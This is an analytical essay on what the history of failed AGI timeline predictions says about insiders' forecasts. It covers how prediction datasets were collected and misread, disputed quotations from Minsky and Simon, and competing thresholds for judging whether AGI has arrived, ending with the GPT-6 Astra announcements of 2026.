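# What failed predictions of imminent AGI say about insiders' timelines

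## The claims, the people who made them and the dispute over what they show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Unlike a program that only plays chess, it could also learn bookkeeping or chemistry. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s, and since late in that decade some of them have said publicly when they expected success. Others have replied that it would take far longer or never happen. Every predicted date in the twentieth century passed without an AGI.

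### AGI, insiders and skeptics

The aim of building AGI predates the term. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", and later authors wrote of "human-level AI". Around 2002 the researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on the subject with Cassio Pennachin under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". By his own account in *A note on AGI as concept* (2022), Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less.

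Developers and researchers share the term AGI but disagree about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the mark at $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a six-level scale, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions years before and still fell short of others. Anyone checking a prediction therefore has to decide first what level of ability counts as AGI.

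A timeline claim is a public statement that AGI will, or will not, exist by some date or within some number of years. A near-term claim puts AGI 20 years away or less. An insider is someone who is building AGI or leads an organisation that is. Herbert Simon, an insider, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is also an insider.

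A skeptic is someone who has publicly argued that AGI is distant, impossible, or out of reach of the methods then in use. Skeptics can disagree sharply with one another. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programming techniques of his day. A critic of techniques can be entirely right even if somebody soon builds an AGI by other means, while a critic who calls AGI impossible would then be wrong. Many people who publish dates, including Good, fit neither description well.

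### Being early and being too sure

A timeline claim can be wrong about the date, about how certain that date is, or both. People arguing about past predictions tend to treat these as the same error.

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions back to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Good guessed 1978 when he wrote in 1962, and "c. 1994 ± 10" when he wrote in 1970. The later range ran from 1984 to 2004, and no ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of it, so Good was too early. We can't tell whether he was also too confident, because "± 10" doesn't specify how likely he thought the range was to contain the date. The miss would be a serious error if he meant 99 percent, but not if he meant 60 percent, since he should then have expected to miss four times in ten.

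John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1977 that he believed the work would take "five to 500 years". That range runs to 2477, so it can't be called overconfident, but it was too wide to plan a research budget around.

Overconfidence means having more certainty than accuracy justifies, and people can be too certain of a late date for AGI, or of "never", as easily as of an early one. If one skeptic in 1970 gave AGI no chance of arriving before 2000 and another gave it a 10 percent chance, then thirty years without AGI were certain on the first view and 90 percent likely on the second. The first skeptic would feel vindicated in 2000, but the absence of AGI would favour his view over the other by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

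Careful forecasters can also put too little weight on an early arrival. Williams (2026) recounts an example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with proven records of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved it in July 2025. Events with those odds happen about once in 43 times, so one such miss doesn't show that the forecasters judged badly, but a string of them would. Repeatedly giving low odds to forecasts that prove right is the opposite fault, underconfidence.

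### From symbolic AI to deep learning

The claims rose and fell with the field's successes and setbacks. AI research began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The leading approach for the next few decades was symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols that stand for things and ideas. Its techniques worked on small problems but failed on large ones. In 1973 two reviews for governments, the Lighthill report in Britain and the American Study Group report in the United States, were extremely negative about the field's prospects, and funding fell sharply in both countries. Funding recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the programs failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen, and by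 the end of the decade the field was in another slump, or "AI winter". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised, on finishing her doctorate in 1990, to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Machine learning, which fits programs to data, then made progress on narrow tasks. From the late 1990s a few small firms openly set out to build AGI, after a decade in which, as Goertzel told Musser, people took anyone who talked about real thinking machines for "a nutcase". Attitudes changed after 2012, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of data, overtook older methods at recognising images and then at many other tasks. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was built on deep learning.

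Mitchell describes the history of AI roughly as a repeating cycle of breakthrough, confident predictions, funding, stalled progress and winter. Muehlhauser read several histories and many of the original predictions and found a less regular pattern. In his view, excitement about AGI itself peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems, and one search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Some of the most prominent warnings during that boom also came from AI researchers. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott and other senior figures worried that expectations had run too high, and the slump they feared began about five years later. If Muehlhauser is right, leading researchers made a burst of early promises about AGI and then few of them discussed it for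 a long time, so the record is not one of steady promises over sixty years.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, insiders have promised AGI for over sixty years, it has not come when they said it would, and listeners should discount the next date they give. Mitchell describes overconfident predictions as being "as old as the field itself" and offers reasons why they recur. One is what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, in which researchers get a machine to do something impressive and mistake it for progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to treating a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards a moon landing. The failed predictions of 1960 are much stronger evidence about today's predictions if the same habit of mind produced both.

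Other critics emphasize financial incentives. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that Musk has quietly moved his date from 2025 to 2027, that he always errs in the direction that helps his share price, and that most reporters repeat the new date without checking the old one. The delay is harder to measure than Marcus allows, because Musk first predicted AI smarter than any one human and later predicted AI that is superhuman at everything digital, a higher threshold. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry, whose leaders promised incredible advances within a few years when ChatGPT arrived and were promising the same two years later.

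The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* also lists past failed predictions by well-known people among its grounds for the unqualified prediction in its title. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, goes further than any of these and calls AGI a dream with no technology behind it. If that is so, there is no correct date to predict, and the record of missed dates is irrelevant.

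The rival interpretation combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that old failed predictions are weak evidence about present ones, and the second is that recent insiders have forecast better than their critics.

The case for setting old failures aside is that hardware and methods have changed so much. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, thought it possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a figure that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The founders also wrote rules by hand, and a prediction that failed because such rules could not capture common sense is weak evidence about networks that learn from data. But every generation has had a new method to point to, such as commercial expert systems in 1980. Brooks (2018), a roboticist, drew a milder lesson from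 the same failures, arguing that human-level intelligence must be very hard to achieve because able people had worked hard at it for sixty years without coming close. His argument is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show how long.

Support for the insiders' forecasting is recent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders had expected it to be only a little faster. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, concedes that the record on capabilities seems to favour the believers over many of their critics. But Todd scored forecasts of things like benchmark results and company revenue. Predicting those a year or two ahead is a different skill from predicting when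 AGI will arrive. An insider could be good at one and poor at the other, in which case both readings would be partly right.

Expecting the old cycle to repeat has also been unreliable. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* raised the question of whether nearly a decade of hype was about to end in a new AI winter. ChatGPT came out the next month, and the boom has continued since. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu reviewed statements by Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, who in November 2024 had called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22 percent the following year. Zitron's claim was confident, though it was about business and has no bearing on when AGI will come. In 2022 Luu had checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong too.

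### Governments, investors and the public

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials negotiating the EU's current budget had not expected AI to "approach human reasoning" until about 2050, but that she and her colleagues now expected it in 2026. According to the speech text published by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, she was arguing for a more flexible budget because the EU allocates 90 percent of the money in advance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of her claim. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission cited statements by Altman, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

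More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year and meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The scientists had good reason to object to the sourcing, because the word of three executives with money at stake is weak support for a public budget. But the date now looks more plausible than they expected. Williams notes that in 2026, the year she named, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to judge as right or wrong, but 2050 now looks like the worse guess. Her case for flexibility hardly needed a date, since not knowing when AGI will come is reason enough to leave some money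 uncommitted.

Acting on a predicted date for AGI costs money. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to the EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, when data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Some of that capacity would be built for ordinary AI services even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI, so not all of the expense can be attributed to the timeline claims. Investors are exposed more directly. According to Musser, the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars. A company that borrows on the expectation of AGI by a certain date can run out of money if AGI arrives ten years late, even if the company was right that it was coming.

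Ignoring a date that proves right also harms governments that have no rules ready and people who have trained for work that machines then take over. Williams knows of no conclusive argument against the believers and thinks the chance that they are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions, even for people who think they are wrong. How heavily it should weigh depends on how likely they are to be right, and insiders often give a year in public without a probability.

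## Collecting the claims and checking what was said

Measuring how far off insiders' dates have been requires a list of their predictions. The famous failures are the easiest to find because other writers have quoted them for decades, but a list of those alone would make it look as if every prediction fails. To make a fair list, researchers need to set a rule before they start searching, and choose claims by that rule regardless of whether they came true.

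### An inclusion rule

A workable rule is to include a statement if a named person made it in public, readers can still check the original text or recording, and it predicts when AGI will or will not exist. "Never" counts as an answer. Predictions about chess or driving belong on a separate list. Some claims are conditional, such as Goertzel's dates for his company Novamente, which depended on funding. These are included with their conditions.

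Each entry should include enough detail for a stranger to check it. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database has a good template. One of its entries covers a 1995 Wired interview with Robert Epstein, founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies. It gives the passage around the quotation, the date, the publication, a note that the words are a direct quote, and the name of the person who logged it. Epstein predicted that AIs linked through the internet would amount to "a world mind". He didn't say when, so the rule would exclude his prediction from a list of timeline claims, even though the entry is well documented.

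Including only dated predictions also excludes much of the skeptical side. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", and John Pierce of Bell Labs told a panel in 1961 that he did not know what was going to happen. Neither remark gives a date to check. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention timing, and he suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less motive to write about it. A list of dated claims will therefore overrepresent people who expected AGI soon, even if the search was careful.

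The collector also needs a rule for repeated claims. Good published four estimates between 1959 and 1970, and counting them all would give one mathematician four times the weight of someone who made a single prediction. Anyone studying how people revise their dates would want all four, but a count of who predicted what should include one per person, or one per person per decade. The collector has to decide in advance which one to keep.

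### The MIRI collection

The main attempt at a systematic search came from the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to go through the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyses those 95.

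In *AI timeline prediction data*, Stuart Armstrong explains how he turned each statement into a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, rounded down, and where someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. If a source pooled several experts' opinions, he used the median. If someone only gave a date for AI below or above human level, he used that date without adjusting it. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or a deadline. He released a second copy of the data without his own estimates and encouraged readers to make theirs. He also kept his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer believed it.

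The research group AI Impacts later edited the collection down to 65 predictions, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed the results of large surveys, duplicate records, repeat predictions by one person less than ten years apart, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data that looked biased beyond repair. It also added predictions it knew of and kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most of them with reasons. These changes had little effect on the overall results. Under Armstrong's interpretation of the statements, the median predicted year stayed at 2030 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

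A larger problem is that the 65 forecasts came mostly from a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent belonged to three. The earliest AI scientists made 5 before 1971, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat supplied 18, and 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, which must be a slip, since 65 minus 46 is 19.) The collectors were working for MIRI, which had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the 1990s circle. Muehlhauser came across other qualifying forecasts in his own reading, and he suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have produced a fairly different list.

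The collection holds fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. The 18 futurists talked to one another regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers. Kruel asked everyone he interviewed roughly the same questions, so about a third of the collection is closer to a survey than to a set of statements people chose to make.

Surveys and public statements can give different dates. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people in seven cases. In three, the survey's median date was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and in the other four there was little or no difference. AI Impacts puts the gap at about a decade and thinks people with surprising views may be more eager to publicize them. The real gap may be wider, because surveys often ask for the year by which someone thinks AGI becomes likely, while a public statement may name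 a later year that the speaker happened to be discussing.

The contrast was sharper in the early 1970s. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it was more than 50 years away. All six pre-1980 predictions in the AI Impacts collection put human-level intelligence less than 30 years away. Someone who read only the published predictions would have thought the field much more optimistic than it was.

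### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and reported that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable. Among the experts' predictions, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-experts' (39 percent). The graphs of waiting times for the two groups looked almost identical. If Armstrong and Sotala were right that expertise added nothing visible to an estimate of when AI would arrive, a listener would have little reason to care whether a date came from an insider.

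AI Impacts found no column in the published spreadsheet that separated experts from non-experts. Eight columns described how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of these was headed "expert authority". It appears to have covered both experts who gave their intuition without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Sixty-two predictions had that label and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Sotala thought the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong accept that the finding rests on a mistake.

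Under that reading, an AI researcher who backed a forecast with a model counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions counted as an expert. Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI, were classed as non-experts. Five people, including Good, Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups. AI Impacts saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries of this sort among the 95, so the labels weren't random, but they matched expertise too loosely to support a conclusion about it.

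Correcting the mistake removes the finding but doesn't establish its opposite. AI Impacts did not have time to repeat the test with experts and non-experts correctly classified. Its own breakdown by field shows that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, but not whose dates were more accurate. Even with the right labels, Armstrong and Sotala would have been comparing how far ahead people placed AGI, not how accurate those predictions were. Two groups could both favour "twenty years" and have very different records if one spoke in 1970 and the other in 2010. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the experts might still be more accurate.

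They also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed, and again saw a close resemblance. This comparison has a selection problem, because a prediction could be among the 15 only if its date had already passed. A 1970 prediction that AGI was eighty years off could not have been included, whether or not it was a good estimate.

### A list with no successes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) takes selection by outcome further. The Living Library describes this online collection as an initiative by Patrick Grady. It has 37 records, the earliest from 1958. Under the rules on its *Methodology & scope* page, the speaker must have had an identifiable role in AI and named a specific year or short window, and the quotation must have a traceable source. The claim must also either be still open or have passed its date and been falsified or retracted. Visitors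 can filter the entries by "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", but there is no category for claims that came true.

Every closed entry is therefore a failure, however good the forecasters were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades all its own forecasts, and for 2018 to 2025 it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Grady's rules would have let in the 23 misses and kept out the 33 hits, so a forecaster who was fully right nearly half the time would look as if he had never been right.

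This doesn't skew the record of claims that AGI would arrive by some date in the twentieth century, because all of those failed. It does skew the record of the narrower claims that Grady files alongside them. His AGI category includes the 1958 prediction by Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It also includes a 2015 remark by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving programme, that his team was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need a driving licence. People have also made correct predictions about chess and driving, but the archive leaves them out. The same problem will affect the open entries. If AGI arrives in 2033, the archive will have no category for predictions that named that year, though it will still list the earlier dates as failures.

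The list also leaves out skeptics' failed predictions that machines would not do something. All 18 entries from 1958 to 2017 are predictions that they would.

Some entries also don't clearly fit Grady's own rules. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". He gave no year, but the archive lists his prediction under 2021. Mark Zuckerberg's entry for the same year quotes him on "one of our goals", and missing a goal is different from missing a forecast. Grady says his purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication", and the archive's title makes clear what it contains. The archive is useful for finding claims, but it shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate.

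Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions each year from enthusiasts and doubters, before anyone knows the outcome, and marks them when they come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. But she marked Marcus correct for predicting that no single system would solve more than four of an agreed set of tasks by the end of that year. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. The sample is therefore still skewed, but it includes successful predictions.

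### What Minsky said to Life

In November 1970 Life magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature by Darrach (1970) about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare and grease a car, then begin to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months. Other researchers told Darrach that this timetable might be somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply.

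Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collected fairly strong evidence of the denial. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both record that Minsky wrote a rebuttal, and Crevier says he vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". If Crevier is right about the timing, the denial came years before 1978, so Minsky was not disowning a forecast that had already failed.

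Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He opens by saying he followed the robot down a corridor as it looked into one room after another, then watched it push a ramp against a platform, roll up and nudge off a block. But Bert Raphael, who helped run the project, told McCorduck that the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. According to Crevier, the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

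None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky's later description of his views is also hard to confirm. He said he had believed in "realism", which he summed up with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find is McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977, which came with the remark that progress needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". A 1978 article attributes the same range to McCarthy, but for domestic robots, which is a different prediction. The earliest known case of Minsky quoting the line is from 1981. Either man may have held this view in 1970, but nobody has found a record from that time of him saying so.

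It is safest to mark the Life quotation as disputed, leave it out of the main count and use what Minsky published under his own name. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was also too early, so his reputation for optimism doesn't depend on Darrach. The eight years in the Life quotation is well within the 20-year limit for near-term claims, but a generation is outside it if it means 25 or 30 years.

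Later writers have mostly repeated the quotation without mentioning Minsky's denial. The archive's entry on Minsky, for example, attributes it to an interview with Life. Darrach's article also quotes Minsky as saying, of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Thirty years later, American Heritage (2001) had him predicting that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". The later version adds a timeframe and drops the hope that computers might keep us. Even Muehlhauser's careful transcription has "will be able to educate itself" where Life printed "will begin to educate itself". The change is harmless, but it's a reason to check the original page.

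### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Everyone agrees that Simon wrote his sentence, but they disagree about what he meant. Muehlhauser traces it to Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*, a short book about how organisations would change. Simon wrote that "technologically" machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do". In the next sentence he turned to economics. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that deal with rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

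Muehlhauser infers that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in so many areas. That reading gives too little weight to the word "comparative". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, illustrates the principle with two office workers. Even if one is better at both management and secretarial work, it may make sense to leave all the secretarial work to the other so that the stronger worker can manage. Similarly, if a computer does accounts a hundred times faster than a clerk but drives a digger only twice as fast as a driver, a firm with few computers will put them on the accounts and keep the driver. People can therefore have jobs even if machines can do everything.

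Simon said that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, which is an AGI claim on any ordinary reading. The context doesn't soften this technical forecast, but it does soften his economic one. He did not expect mass unemployment by then, and anyone who quotes him as though he did is exaggerating.

Another essay Simon wrote in 1960, about the corporation of 1985, offers some support for Muehlhauser's side. According to Langlois, who thinks the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well, Simon wrote that people had kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". A machine that could match people at that would be close to an AGI, so perhaps Simon did not expect one soon. But he was again writing about comparative advantage, and about what people had kept so far. The claim belongs on the list, with a note about the doubt.

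Sources also date the prediction differently. The archive's entry on Simon takes the sentence from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which puts the deadline in 1985, and American Heritage also gives it as "by 1985". Someone who used both Muehlhauser and the archive could record one prediction twice, with deadlines five years apart. Dating each claim from its earliest known publication avoids this.

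### From a sentence to a year

People phrase their predictions in ways that are hard to compare, and Armstrong's midpoints can make the problem worse. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, yet a midpoint rule can put them fifty years apart. It instead records one or both of two dates for each statement. The minimum probable year is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AGI is more likely than not, and the maximum improbable year is the latest year by which it implies that AGI is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a maximum improbable year of 2080.

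Simon's sentence is easy to convert. He published it in 1960, so "within twenty years" sets a deadline of 1980. He wrote without hedging that machines "will be capable", so he must have thought success by then more likely than not. He may privately have thought it likely by 1970 too, but the sentence doesn't imply that, so the minimum probable year is 1980. The sentence has no maximum improbable year, because "within" allows success at any time before the deadline. Armstrong's rule would give 1970 if Armstrong took the phrase as a range and 1980 if he took it as an end date.

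McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" runs from 1982 to 2477. The lower end implies that AGI was unlikely by 1982, so that is the maximum improbable year. The minimum probable year is 2477, because McCarthy did not say how he spread his expectations across the range, and only at its end does the statement commit him to better than even odds. The midpoint rule gives 2229, a year he never mentioned.

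A minimum probable year is a limit on what someone has committed to, and the person's real expectation may be much earlier, so McCarthy's 2477 does not show when he expected AGI. The question asked can also make the recorded year too late. Someone who thinks AGI likely by 2020 will say yes when asked whether it will exist in 2060, and will be recorded as 2060. Extreme entries also make the mean nearly useless. The mean minimum probable year in the AI Impacts collection is 2067 and the median is 2037. Adding McCarthy's 2477 to a set of 65 entries with that mean would raise the mean by about six years and hardly move the median.

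Conditional predictions need particular care. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. But he added that this held if it was done in the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he put that chance at 60 percent and thought that, if it was done in that time, there was an 80 percent chance of its being done by 1989. The overall chance by 1989 would then be 48 percent, just short of even. His words strictly imply only better than even odds by 2059, so 2059 should be recorded as the minimum probable year, with the twenty-year guess beside it as a conditional claim.

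## Deciding whether a claim came true and how far off it was

A forecast may be impossible to score even after its wording has been checked. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to grade and found many of them too vague. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but at nothing else would count.

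The threshold of a timeline claim is the level of ability that counts as AGI. Two graders who agree about what today's AI can do could still grade the same forecast differently if they use different thresholds. Suppose someone said in 2013 that AGI would exist within ten years. That forecast came true more or less on time if AGI means a machine that can chat like a person, but if it means a machine that can do everybody's job, the forecast failed and was three years overdue by December 2026.

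### Four thresholds

The lowest threshold in common use is conversation that passes for human, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer said that AI had passed this point "a long time ago", and Brockman did not dispute it. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, could probably already fool people who weren't looking for a machine, so 2023 to 2025 is a fair range for this threshold. A judge who had an hour and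 knew how chatbots tend to write might still identify one.

Some people think AGI arrived with fluent language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because people can ask a program that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of tasks. He considers the early language models general but not very good, and a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow.

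A higher threshold is the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His test is easier in that machines don't have to outperform people, but harder in that the charter requires only most of the work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's old definition as "all economically valuable work", a one-word change that would put the date years later.

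The word "valuable" is also a problem. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If care workers' pay doubled, care would make up a larger share of valuable work, and a machine that couldn't provide care would be further from AGI even though it hadn't changed.

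Machines have not reached this threshold, though they are much closer than they were. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and 41.4 percent on the AutomationBench benchmark. Reliability is the larger problem. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 percent success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate. Few employers would accept even 80 percent from a bookkeeper. The article also describes a San Francisco shop under an AI manager that fell behind on the rent, approved leave blindly and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

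Employment figures alone can't show whether a claim came true, because the charter is about what machines can do, and firms may take years to reorganise around a machine that can already do the work. The figures Huxiu cites are also mixed. In a European Central Bank survey, firms that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be adding staff, but another finding was that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than expected.

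I. J. Good set a much higher threshold in 1965 with his ultraintelligent machine, which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A single counterexample is enough to show that a machine falls short of it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, but more slowly. Astra is better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but Good's definition covers every kind of thinking, so the verdict for this threshold is also "not yet".

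Simon's phrase "any work that a man can do" implies a threshold of all work, including physical work. Astra has no body. Robots can weld and drive, but no machine can walk into a stranger's house and reliably make coffee (a test usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak), let alone do plumbing and nursing. So this threshold hasn't been met either, and it is probably further off than the one for office work. However, Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural, so a large enough collection of specialised machines would make his sentence true without any one of them being an AGI.

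AGI defined as the ability to do the full range of intellectual work lies between the charter's threshold and Good's. It excludes physical work such as digging and lifting, and it doesn't require a machine to beat the best person at everything. No publicly known machine had reached it by December 2026. Besides unreliability over long tasks, another shortfall, according to Huxiu, was that Astra invented its own notation to solve unfamiliar puzzles but didn't keep it, so it couldn't build on that notation in the next task as a person would.

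### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached consequences to reaching AGI, so a declaration would once have had a definite meaning.

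Brockman was more cautious in the Stratechery interview, which he recorded before the release. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which a pollster could at least check. According to Forlini, he also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. If he is right, any scoring method that needs a single arrival date will be somewhat artificial, and recording a range will often be more accurate.

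Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, had no such reservations. On 6 September he wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, in March, to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which is an unusual threshold for AGI. Anyone can test the March claim by looking for such a business. In September Huang named no threshold, and Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang's interest in selling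 chips doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

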